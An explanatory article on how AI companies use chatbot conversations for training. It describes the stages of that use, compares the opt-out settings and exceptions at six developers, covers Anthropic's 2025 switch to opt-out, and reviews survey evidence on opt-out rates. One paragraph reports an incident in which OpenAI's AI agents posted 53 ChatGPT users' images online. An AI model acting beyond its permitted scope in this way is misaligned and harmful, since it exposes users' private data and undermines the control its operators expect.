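# Training AI models on user conversations: consent, opt-outs and the effects on alignment

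## How a conversation becomes training data

Most large AI companies train their models partly on the conversations people have with their chatbots. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models first learn from web pages and other text that people wrote for other purposes. Unlike that text, conversations show what people ask chatbots for and how they react to the responses.

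In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 documents from six big American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. They based their conclusion about Amazon on a notice in its chat window, because the company's written policies did not mention AI training.

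*Conversation data* means what users type, upload or say to an AI system, its replies, and signals such as ratings, edits and follow-up messages. The *default* is the setting that applies if a user does nothing. Under an *opt-out* rule, the company uses conversations for training unless the user refuses. Under an *opt-in* rule, it uses them only if the user first agrees. *Alignment* is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend and what is good for users and others. Those two standards can differ. For example, a developer may want people to spend hours a day with its chatbot, which may not benefit them. Training on conversation data can affect how well a model meets both standards.

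### From the chat window to the dataset

The companies describe only in outline how a conversation becomes training data, so this section uses an invented example. Ruth, who has an ordinary consumer account, tells a chatbot that she is the only vet on her island, that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and that her back aches. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the chatbot replies that a normal dose with food is fine. Ruth objects that her pharmacist has warned her the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, and she pastes in his email, which includes both their names and his phone number. The chatbot apologises and agrees with the pharmacist.

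The company's servers log the conversation as it happens because the chatbot needs the earlier messages to write the next one. The log holds more than the text on the screen. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, voice transcripts, feedback, device details, the user's general location and even the intermediate "thinking steps" its model produces before answering. Developers set some limits on what they use for training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on the whole of a conversation but not on raw files that Claude reaches through a connected service such as Google Drive, unless the user copies their text into the chat. If Ruth were using Claude, this policy would allow Anthropic to train on the email she pasted.

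Ruth has never opened the settings menu, so the default applies, and under an opt-out rule her chat remains eligible for training. Even if she had opted out, some of her chats could still be used. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down on a reply, the entire conversation may be used for training. Anthropic may also train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules, on chats that its safety systems flag.

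A chat that passes this check can still identify Ruth. *De-identification* means removing names, contact details and similar data so that a text is harder to trace to a person. Unlinking the chat from her account is the easier step. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company does this automatically before it uses a chat, and then filters or obscures sensitive data. Removing names from the text is harder because Ruth typed them into the chat herself.

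OpenAI has published a small model for this second job, called Privacy Filter, and uses a version of it internally. The model labels each word or word fragment as one of eight categories of private detail, including people, addresses, phone numbers, dates and passwords, or as none of them. Software then replaces each labelled stretch with a placeholder. In OpenAI's sample email, this removes the sender's name, her phone number and a product launch date, but the message is still understandable. On a standard test set, the filter caught about 98% of the personal details.

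A filter like this should remove both names and the phone number from Ruth's chat. It would probably leave "the only vet on her island", since none of the eight categories covers an occupation, and anyone who knows the island could identify the vet from that phrase. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss unusual identifiers. King and colleagues argue more broadly that removing names does not hide what the context of a conversation reveals. They also found that 2025 policies from Amazon, Google and Meta did not state whether the companies de-identify personal data before training on it.

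A person or a program then selects which chats to use, since a developer has far more than its staff could read and need not train on all of them. Google writes that human reviewers see "a subset of chats", and OpenAI writes that it may send "select portions" of content to outside firms for annotation (labelling). Neither company explains how it chooses. The choice matters because a random sample would seldom include a question about warfarin, while a sample of chats in which the user objected to a reply would quickly turn up Ruth's. But the second sample would also fill the dataset with users who argue and are not always right.

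A person may now read the chat. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that hundreds of contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real prompts. People also review chats at Anthropic and Google, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Google's reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. A competent reviewer of Ruth's chat would mark the first reply as inaccurate and write an answer that opens with the bleeding risk.

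A person doesn't strictly need to read the conversation, because Ruth has already left her own judgement. *User feedback* can be explicit, meaning the ratings a user gives on purpose, or implicit, meaning the satisfaction or annoyance that a developer infers from what the user does next. Ruth didn't click a rating, but her objection is implicit feedback that a program could detect. The companies don't disclose in their help pages how heavily they rely on such signals. OpenAI says only that conversation data helps it "better understand user needs and preferences".

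### What the developer does with it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Training shows the model an example, measures how far its output is from the target, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". An untrained model completes it at random, but after training on millions of sentences, the model tends to complete it with "right", "around" or "back". A given use of Ruth's chat changes the chatbot only if it shifts the chatbot's own weights.

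The least selective way to train a chatbot on conversations is to use them for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. A developer can mix conversations into that text or continue pretraining on them afterwards. This changes the chatbot only crudely, because unless the developer cuts something out, the model is trained to predict every word of the exchange, including Ruth's question, the correction and the bad advice about ibuprofen.

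For fine-tuning, the developer selects a smaller set of prompts, each with a reply worth imitating. Training again changes the chatbot's weights, this time to make those replies more likely. Ruth's chat would contribute her question, paired with the reviewer's rewritten answer instead of the original answer.

A reviewer can also contribute without writing anything. Suppose the chatbot drafts two answers to Ruth's question, and the reviewer prefers the one that mentions bleeding. The developer can use that preference to train a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to score replies. Training pushes the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score, and with enough comparisons it can score replies that no person has seen. The chatbot itself doesn't change until the developer uses the reward model's scores to train it.

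The chatbot changes in the next stage, reinforcement learning. It writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's weights to favour the kind of reply that scored well. Ruth's chat can enter this process twice, once as a training prompt and once through the judgement already built into the reward model. A single opinion also has its widest effect at this stage. A preference for answers that warn about drug interactions will affect replies to people who take quite different drugs, and a mistaken preference will spread in the same way.

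Other uses do not change the chatbot's weights. A safety classifier is a separate model that sorts conversations, for example into harmful and harmless, so that the company can block or review the harmful ones. Google lists updating such classifiers among its purposes for processing chats. Ruth's question would be a useful harmless example, because a classifier whose only training examples about blood thinners are sinister will block many innocent questions about them. Users would notice the difference, even though the model that answers them would be the same.

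In evaluation, the developer puts Ruth's question to a new version of the chatbot and checks whether the warning appears. This informs the staff but doesn't train the model. OpenAI lists measuring model quality and informing later training among its uses of the data that business customers choose to share. Evaluation can still have a large effect on the public, because a team that sees its new model fail on warfarin may delay the release or write new training examples. A chatbot can also ask Ruth about her back next week without having been trained on her conversation, because memory features store notes about a user and add them to that user's later prompts.

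OpenAI and Google do not specify which of these uses consumers' chats go into. OpenAI names information from users, human trainers and researchers as one of three main sources for its models. It lists the stages of development as data preparation, pretraining, post-training (the usual umbrella term for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) and evaluation, but does not say which sources it uses at which stage. Its statement that ChatGPT improves by "further training" on conversations could describe any of the uses that change weights. Google's account of its reviewers' suggested replies sounds like fine-tuning, or possibly reward modelling, but the company does not use either term. These accounts also do not disclose how many conversations are used, or what share of the training data they make up.

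Companies also often write only that they "may" use a chat. But in a September 2026 Reuters story, which ran in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, OpenAI, former employees and outside researchers all said that the company relies on anonymised user data for part of its training. The story covered an accident in which OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses such data for training. The company declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, so they may have been pictures that ChatGPT made rather than ones users uploaded. OpenAI said that it removes metadata, names and other contact information before using the data, but three people familiar with its practices said that some identifying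 details might survive.

### Why a later refusal does not undo it

Suppose Ruth finds the setting a month later and switches it off. The change applies only from then on. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after an opt-out. Anthropic also stops using a user's stored chats in future training runs, but its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that the data stays in runs already under way and in models already trained.

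Removing a chat from a finished model is harder than deleting it from a database, because the model doesn't store the chat as a record in one place. Training on Ruth's chat changed a great many weights by tiny amounts, other examples changed the same weights before and afterwards, and only the total remains. The developer cannot simply subtract her chat's share, since every later adjustment started from weights that the chat had already changed. The dependable remedy is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on her chat and train it again without that chat, which is enormously expensive for a large model. If the chat was also used to train a reward model, the developer would have to rebuild that as well.

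De-identification makes removing chats harder still, even from the datasets, where deletion is technically simple. It hides the user's identity from contractors, but it also keeps the company from finding a chat when the user asks to delete it. OpenAI erases chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

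OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that their models do not keep copies of training text. This is a fair description of how weights work, but it is too reassuring, because models can still memorize some of that text. *Memorization* means storing training text closely enough that someone can extract it, and it happens most readily with passages that occur many times in the data. OpenAI removes duplicates to "reduce the risk of repeating training data", which would be unnecessary if models never repeated it. Anthropic likewise says only that its techniques make reproduction less likely. A single chat like Ruth's is much less likely to resurface word for word than a passage that appears a thousand times. Her chat probably changes very slightly how the model answers questions about warfarin.

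### Consumer and business accounts

If Ruth had asked her question from a business account, it would normally have been logged but not used for training, because the rule for organisations is opt-in. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, enterprise, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which other firms use to build its models into their software. Anthropic also excludes commercial customers' chats unless the customer joins a partner programme, opts in another way or submits material as feedback.

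Part of the explanation is legal. When Anthropic handles personal data for a commercial customer, it treats the customer as the "controller" and itself as the "processor". In European data protection law, the controller decides what the data is for, and the processor acts on the controller's instructions. A processor that trained its own general-purpose models on the data would be using it for its own purposes. There is probably a commercial reason too. Hospitals and law firms owe confidentiality to other people, employ staff who read contracts, and can take a large account to a competitor, which gives them leverage that an individual consumer lacks.

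King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which paying customers get by default the privacy that consumers must seek out or cannot have. More precisely, the tiers depend on the type of contract. Anthropic applies the same consumer rules to its free plan and its paid Pro and Max plans, including when someone uses Claude Code, its programming tool, through one of these plans. People switch between contract types without noticing. For example, when an employee pastes a client's file into a personal account, the consumer rules apply to it, whatever the employer's own agreement provides.

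## What each provider does by default, and how users can refuse

Because Ruth has a personal account, almost every large provider would treat her chat about warfarin as available for training until she objects. The companies differ in how she can object and in how much they keep using after she does.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their rules in help pages, such as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Two outside reviews cover Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* covers six services, and ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, compares ten. Table entries marked "2025" come from policies that King and colleagues read in May of that year, and the companies may have changed them since. A dash means none of these reviewers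 describes a rule.

| Company | Training default | Where to refuse | What it may still use | Retention | Human review | Under-18s | Connected apps, agents and other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Rated conversations; sessions in its Daybreak programme | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes; refusal stops review for training, but not for security, support or legal reasons | Accounts from 13 (2025); a parent may manage the setting | Separate setting for Codex, its coding agent |
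| Anthropic | On; new users see the choice at sign-up | Settings, Privacy, "Improve Claude for everyone" | Rated and safety-flagged chats | Up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training; up to 2 years for flagged chats | Not specified in its policies (2025) | No accounts | Excludes raw files from connected services; includes data from Claude for Chrome |
| Google | On for adults (October 2026) | Gemini's History settings | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for reviewed chats | Yes; safety review continues after refusal | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in (2025) | Includes data from connected apps |
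| Microsoft | On | Copilot's privacy settings, "Training on conversation activity" | – | 30 days for uploaded files; not indefinite for chats (2025) | Not specified (2025) | No training on signed-in minors (2025) | Includes data from Bing, MSN and ads (2025) |
| Meta | On | No simple switch in the US; objection form in the EU and UK | Chats with Meta AI, for US users | As long as Meta needs the data (2025) | Yes, according to press reports (2025) | Accounts from 13; no separate rule (2025) | Includes public posts, comments and captions |
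| xAI | On | Grok's Data Controls, plus a separate setting on X | Chats by people who are not logged in | About 30 days for private chats | – | – | Includes public X posts unless the user refuses separately |

### Finding the switch

A journalist at Tom's Guide turned off training in ChatGPT in less than a minute. If a user has an account, the choice applies on the web and on mobile devices; otherwise it applies only in the browser where they made it.

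One setting seldom covers everything a company collects. OpenAI has separate controls for voice mode and for the extra context that Codex takes from a programmer's working environment. Opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change the Codex setting. Grok has a setting for conversations, and X, the social network, has another for public posts, likes and interactions. xAI trains on this X data by default, even if the person has never opened Grok. According to ConductAtlas, people who use Grok without logging in have no documented way to refuse. ConductAtlas also found no training opt-out in the terms it reviewed from Perplexity, an AI search service, or Midjourney, an image generator.

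Of the six companies in the table, Meta makes refusal hardest. In the United States it offers only a form for people whose personal data has appeared in an AI reply, and Tom's Guide notes that Meta does not guarantee to act on it. Users in the EU and UK can file a formal objection, which Meta must review. Meta can evidently exclude a person's data when the law requires it, so the lack of an opt-out setting in the United States looks like a business decision rather than a technical limit. Making a Facebook or Instagram account private keeps its posts out of training, but not the user's conversations with Meta AI.

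Several companies also let users refuse training for individual conversations. ChatGPT's temporary chats, Claude's incognito chats and Grok's private chats are not used for training, whatever the user's main setting. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, however, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's settings. Meta has begun to introduce an "Incognito Chat" as well. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* says that Meta's servers process the question only to answer it and store nothing.

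### What companies still use after a refusal

Chats can still be used for training after a user has turned the training setting off. This most commonly happens when the user rates a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic and OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation. Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it.

Google collects more. When a Gemini user who has refused training submits feedback, the company takes the last 24 hours of their chats, including any uploads and material from connected apps. Someone who asked about warfarin in the morning and reported a badly summarised email that evening could send Google the warfarin chat too. People then review this material. Companies need context to understand a complaint, and the user chose to send one. But a user could easily think a thumbs-down rates only one reply,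 and not realise that their refusal doesn't cover the chats sent with it.

The other common exception is for safety. Anthropic, for example, may still train on flagged chats even if the user has opted out. This exception is reasonable because people who plan to misuse a chatbot have every reason to opt out, and a safety classifier would be weaker if its developers could never learn from their chats. But users cannot tell when the exception applies because, as Tom's Guide points out, Anthropic does not define exactly what triggers a flag or promise to notify anyone. The permitted uses also seem to have grown. Anthropic's older policy let it use flagged chats to detect and punish violations of its rules. The 2026 clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, adds a third purpose, to "advance AI safety research", which could cover much more.

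OpenAI has a narrower exception for Daybreak, one of its "Trusted Access" programmes for more sensitive work. It may train on Daybreak sessions from a personal account, even if the user has turned off the main training switch, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. This exception affects only people who have joined the programme, whereas Anthropic's classifiers can flag a user's conversation without the user knowing.

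People may still read a user's chats after the user refuses training. OpenAI lists four reasons its staff or contractors may look at user content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters and improving models. Opting out removes only the last reason. Google also continues to use human reviewers to protect its users and services after a user opts out. It says Gemini's settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services. The notice does not explain what Google counts as anonymised, so it is unclear how much this exception covers.

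These exceptions cover more data as chatbots turn into agents that read email, browse the web and operate other software, because an agent gathers material that the user did not paste in and may never look at. Anthropic's exclusion of raw files from connected services does not cover data collected through Claude for Chrome, its browser tool. Google has no such exclusion. When Gemini operates an Android app for someone whose activity setting is on, it takes screenshots of whatever the app displays. Trained reviewers look at the screenshots, and Google then uses them to improve its services.

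Since March 2026, Google's notice has also covered chats that people import from other AI services, according to ConductAtlas. Someone who refused training at Anthropic could therefore make years of conversations available to Google by moving them to Gemini. Microsoft never trains on files that people upload to Copilot, and it deletes them after 30 days.

### When refusing costs something else

Until November 2026, a single setting in Google's Gemini, "Keep activity", controlled both training and chat history, so anyone who turned it off to refuse training also lost their saved conversations. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* called this a trade-off that users shouldn't have to make. Turning the setting off also disconnected Gemini from Google Workspace, the company's email and document software, and disabled Tasks, which lets Gemini carry out jobs in a remote browser.

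Paying for Gemini did not make it easier to refuse training. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) noted that Google's help pages did not distinguish between free and paid plans. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber complained that Google made them choose between keeping the context of long-running projects and keeping confidential work private, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not.

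OpenAI started out the same way. Its first control, which *Openai chatgpt chat history data* described in April 2023, switched off history and training together. The two are now separate, so a ChatGPT user who refuses training keeps every saved chat. A company must store a conversation before it can train on it, but it can also store one for the user without training on it.

Google now also lets Gemini users keep their conversation history while refusing to have it used for training, once they have the update. It announced the change on 16 November 2026 and planned to introduce it worldwide over the following weeks (Aubard, 2026, *Vos conversations Gemini ne doivent plus forcément servir à entraîner l’IA*).

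Accounts of Gemini's new defaults conflict. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, wrote that both settings are off by default. Сизов (2026), in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, wrote that both are off by default only for people who had already turned off Keep activity. For everyone else, history stays on and training is a separate choice. This narrower version is more believable, since a company that had just stopped training on most of its users' chats would surely have announced it. Neither writer says whether the training setting starts on or off for users who had left Keep activity on. It probably starts on, because Keep activity already allowed training and McNeal describes the new control as a way to opt out.

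The same update made refusal worse in one respect, by lengthening storage for the users who had asked Google to keep as little as possible. *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Google used to delete chats after 72 hours if the user had turned history off, and now keeps them for up to two months. The longer period also applies to temporary chats. OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs for about 30 days. Google does not train on these chats. It says it needs them to respond to users, process feedback and protect its services, but it did not answer Сизов's question about what had prompted the change.

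In July 2026 Google also began applying an opt-out approach to Search, where it will train on photos and other material that people upload unless they opt out, according to Axios. The Search settings are separate from those in Gemini. If someone opts out only in Gemini and then uploads a photo of a pill packet to Search, Google may still train on the photo.

### How Anthropic changed its default

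Anthropic used to be the exception among the large American developers because it did not train on consumers' chats by default. Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, it trained on them only if its systems had flagged them, the user had reported them or the user had explicitly opted in. According to *Anthropic users face a new choice*, it also told users that it would delete their prompts and the replies from its servers within 30 days, unless the chats were flagged or it had legal reasons to keep them longer.

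In late August 2025, Anthropic reversed its default rule for training on chats. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, compared the two versions of the policy for the Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the old policy, Anthropic trained on a chat only if the user had enabled the setting, whereas the new policy allowed training unless the user had disabled it. Both versions made exceptions for flagged and reported chats.

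Existing users learned of this from a pop-up window headed with the new terms. The window had an "Accept" button and, below it, a training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to both the terms and the training. Anthropic would start using their data immediately, according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*.

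Users could put off the decision for only a few weeks. The first deadline was 28 September, according to heise's *Opt-out required*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* now gives 8 October. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users had the same choice when they signed up.

Anthropic's new rule covered only new or resumed chats, so an old conversation stayed out of training unless the user continued it. Because the rule covered "the entire related conversation", asking a follow-up question in an old chat presumably brought its earlier messages under the new terms too.

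If a user allows training, Anthropic now also keeps their chats longer, for up to five years in de-identified form. It told users who refused that its existing 30-day period would continue. Its current help page defines that period more exactly as the time Anthropic takes to erase a chat from its servers after the user deletes it. Conversations that users have rated also have a five-year limit, down from ten years in an older version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*.

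The company's two main reasons for the change were that conversations would help it detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer harmless chats flagged, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It justified keeping chats for five years by the time a model takes to develop, which heise put at 18 to 24 months. That would explain keeping a chat for about two years, but five years covers at least two full development cycles. The better argument, also reported by heise, is that consistent data over a long period makes models' behaviour more stable.

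Critics doubted that these were the only motives. *Anthropic users face a new choice* offered other theories after Anthropic answered its reporter's question about the reasons for the change with a link to the company's blog post. heise pointed to intense competition in the AI market. Wheeler noted that the move brought Anthropic into line with other large providers, whose opt-out rules had already raised concerns about how much control users have.

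Anthropic's reasons for wanting conversations are plausible, but it could also have asked users for them under the old opt-in rule. To justify changing the default, it needed to show that too few people would volunteer, or that the volunteers would be too unusual to learn from. Anthropic made neither argument in its announcement.

### How much the policies disclose

Users have to read many documents to learn what a company does with their chats. King and colleagues read them for six developers that, by some estimates, account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to more specific notices and help pages. Then they opened new accounts and collected any documents that the sign-up screens, chat windows and settings pointed to.

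The researchers labelled passages in the 28 documents by topic, such as retention, children's data or sharing with other firms. Most of the topics came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strictest state privacy law in the United States. Others came from European law, and the researchers devised some themselves to cover AI training. A second member of the team checked each person's labels. They avoided using language models for the labelling because they did not trust the models' accuracy.

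Important facts were often missing from the main policy. Nearly every company described some practices only in a secondary document, and OpenAI spread its rules over at least six. The researchers found it hard to piece the rules together and thought consumers might find it practically impossible. Things have improved a little since then, at least at OpenAI, whose current help page puts the opt-out switch and most of the exceptions in one place.

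The study's text and tables do not always agree. According to the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but a table lists one. The researchers may have disagreed about whether a switch that also deleted chat history counted as clear. The text also describes all six companies as seeming to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, while the table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. These findings are compatible if the table covers only ordinary chats.

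King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies seem to train on children's chats, but this finding is weaker than it first appears. One of the four, Google, used data from 13- to 18-year-olds in 2025 only if they opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI trained on children's chats because the companies accepted users from age 13 and did not mention treating them differently. Microsoft explicitly ruled out training on signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic barred minors but did not verify ages. OpenAI has since begun letting parents manage the training setting for a teenager's account if it is linked to their own.

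A study of policies can only show what companies reserve the right to do. King and colleagues went further, arguing that "may" train on conversations should be read as "does" unless a company rules it out. That is a sensible assumption for a cautious user, but it is not evidence of what any particular company does.

### What users have and have not agreed to

Under a plain opt-out rule, Ruth has agreed to the company's terms and has not objected to training, but she may never have thought about it. King and colleagues consider such defaults at odds with the principle of consent and recommend that lawmakers require opt-in. Companies do not always claim to have consent. European data protection law also lets them process data without it on the basis of *legitimate interests*, if the processing passes a balancing test and people can object. Every company in the study that discussed European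 law relied on this basis. Anthropic's stated interests, quoted by Wheeler, include ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society".

Google uses both approaches in the same app. It relies on legitimate interests to train on typed chats, and on consent to train on voice recordings and on the video and screens that people share in live conversations. It uses these recordings only if the user turns a setting on. The distinction makes some sense, because a voice can identify a person. But the transcripts of live conversations fall under the general activity setting, so Google may still be training on what was said in them even if the user never agreed to share recordings.

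Anthropic's pop-up is harder to classify as opt-in or opt-out. Everyone who kept using Claude had to click something, which a buried setting doesn't require. But clicking "Accept" shows only that the person left the switch as Anthropic had set it, and people who want to get back to work may do that without reading. Commentators have had trouble naming the arrangement. Tom's Guide calls it a "training opt-in", and King and colleagues describe the change in a footnote as a move from opt-out to opt-in, the reverse of what their main text reports. A window with two equally prominent buttons and nothing preselected would clearly have been an opt-in, because users would have had to make the choice themselves.

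The wording of a switch matters too. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues call "guiltshaming" because it makes refusal look like a failure to help other people. Anthropic has since adopted almost the same phrase. The label is not false, since a developer may well use chats to make a better model, but it omits what the user gives up, and a person could read it without realising that it refers to training on private conversations. Microsoft's label, "Training on conversation activity", describes much more clearly what the switch does.

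A few services show that opt-in is workable. The company behind Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, does not train on customers' content unless they have explicitly agreed, according to ConductAtlas. It makes an exception for inputs that it flags for security review. Cursor users who haven't agreed to training can therefore be fairly confident that their code stays out of it, whereas programmers who use Claude Code through a personal plan have to check a setting first.

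Other services don't train on users' chats. King and colleagues report that Apple does not use its users' data to train its models, and that Proton, a Swiss privacy company, keeps no logs of what people ask its chatbot or what it answers. Apple handles what it can on the user's device and sends harder requests to a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system uses the data only to fulfil the request, and that the company cannot access the content. This design limits how much Apple can learn about a person to personalise its answers. Axios adds that the protection ends if the user passes a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

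These designs protect users better than a promise not to train, because a company can withdraw a promise. Anthropic's promise to its earlier users lasted until August 2025. A company that has kept conversations can change its terms and ask for permission to train on them, whereas Proton would have no old chats to train on if it changed its policy.

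## How many people opt out, and who they are

No major AI provider appears to have published the share of its users who refuse training. Research on usage also tends to leave these people out. Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded anyone who had opted out. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study, paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their full chat histories. This method selects for people willing to sell their conversations, and about two-thirds of the volunteers were men.

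Any estimate of the opt-out rate therefore has to come from surveys of chatbot users and from similar choices in other fields.

### What chatbot users report

The closest thing to a measured opt-out rate comes from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each person read descriptions of four of nine privacy controls. Of the roughly 157 who read about the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in such conversations, which is only about 22 people. These users had unusually private things to protect, so the rate may be lower among people whose conversations are less personal.

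Many users don't know they can opt out. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out of training, and 76.5% were not sure. About 36% knew that companies could train on what they typed. People seldom change a setting they don't know about, so the opt-out rate in this group was probably below 14%.

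Awareness may have risen since then, particularly among Claude users, who have all had to respond to Anthropic's pop-up. But in June 2026, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* found that 53% of 1,944 American adults did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The sample included people who don't use chatbots, and DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative, so it benefits from public concern about training. In the same survey, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training on their chats. A low opt-out rate would therefore be poor evidence that users approve.

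Some people who dislike training and know they can turn it off still leave it on. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) interviewed ChatGPT users when turning off training in OpenAI's settings also turned off chat history. Some wanted to opt out but left training on to keep their history. OpenAI also offered an opt-out form that let users keep their history, but the link to it was in a help article.

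OpenAI has since separated the two settings, but users still find the choice confusing. Participants in the survey by Kwesi and colleagues rated the training opt-out as the least protective of the nine controls. One did not know whether the chats would train "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Others first realised that companies might train on their conversations when they read about the opt-out, and then doubted it would work. About one participant in six thought no control would give meaningful protection, and people who believe that have little reason to look for one.

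The wording can also change someone's mind. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study of students, one participant said they would opt out, then decided to keep sharing after reading a description consistent with ChatGPT's own. Four others turned training off when a privacy panel showed them the control. A sixth left training on because they had already removed most of the sensitive details from their messages, so a count of opt-outs would not include this student even though they cared about privacy.

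### How strongly defaults affect other choices

Research on defaults can show how much a preselected answer matters, but not how many chatbot users refuse. In the classic privacy study, *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked members of an online panel whether researchers could contact them about more health surveys. In the first experiment, of 277 people, 48.2% agreed when they had to tick "Notify me" to accept, and 96.3% agreed when they had to tick "Do NOT notify me" to refuse.

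That gap combines the effects of the default and the wording, which changed together. To separate them, the researchers also tried each sentence with the box already ticked. They then ran a second experiment on 235 people, with "yes" and "no" buttons. Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans (*Defaults versus framing*, 2023). The table gives the percentage who agreed to further contact.

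| Study | Wording | Refusal preselected | No default | Agreement preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, first experiment | "Notify me" | 48.2 | – | 73.8 |
| | "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2 | – | 96.3 |
| Johnson and colleagues, second experiment | "Notify me" | 59.9 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| | "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2 | 70.8 | 76.9 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | "Notify me" | 88.6 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
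| | "Do NOT notify me" | 33.6 | 25.3 | 27.6 |

In the original experiments, changing only the default moved agreement by 26 to 33 percentage points. In the repeat, the overall effect disappeared, with 61.1% agreeing under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. Wording mattered far more than the default, perhaps because answering "no" to "Do NOT notify me" is an awkward way to say yes. The second of the original experiments had only about 40 people per group, so chance may have inflated the result.

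Defaults do affect choices elsewhere. Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated an experiment on organ donation, in which 73.5% agreed to donate under opt-out and 62.5% under opt-in, compared with 82% and 42% in the original. Jachimowicz and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis, *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For a choice between two options, that means people pick the preselected one about 27% more, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*. The effect varied widely between studies, and the average may be too high, since published experiments on nudges tend to report larger effects than American government "nudge units" do.

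Every participant in these experiments saw the question. A chatbot's setting is usually in a menu that many users never open, so some people keep the default because they don't know about the setting, and others because they tend to accept a preselected answer. The share of users who keep the default is therefore probably higher for chatbots than for surveys, but this is an extrapolation.

Apple's tracking prompt is a closer match to an opt-in rule for a consumer product. iPhone apps must get a person's permission before sharing their data with other companies. But many apps first show their own screen encouraging people to agree (Lin and Strulov-Shlain 2024, *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*), and specialist firms advertise ways to raise the opt-in rate. An app's opt-in rate therefore reflects both persuasion and what people want. People may also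 feel differently about the use of their conversations than about tracking.

### England's opt-out for health records

The best count of actual refusals comes from England's National Data Opt-out, which lets patients stop the NHS from using their confidential records for research and planning. The published rate is the number of opt-outs divided by the number of patients registered with a family doctor, so it doesn't depend on people remembering whether they opted out.

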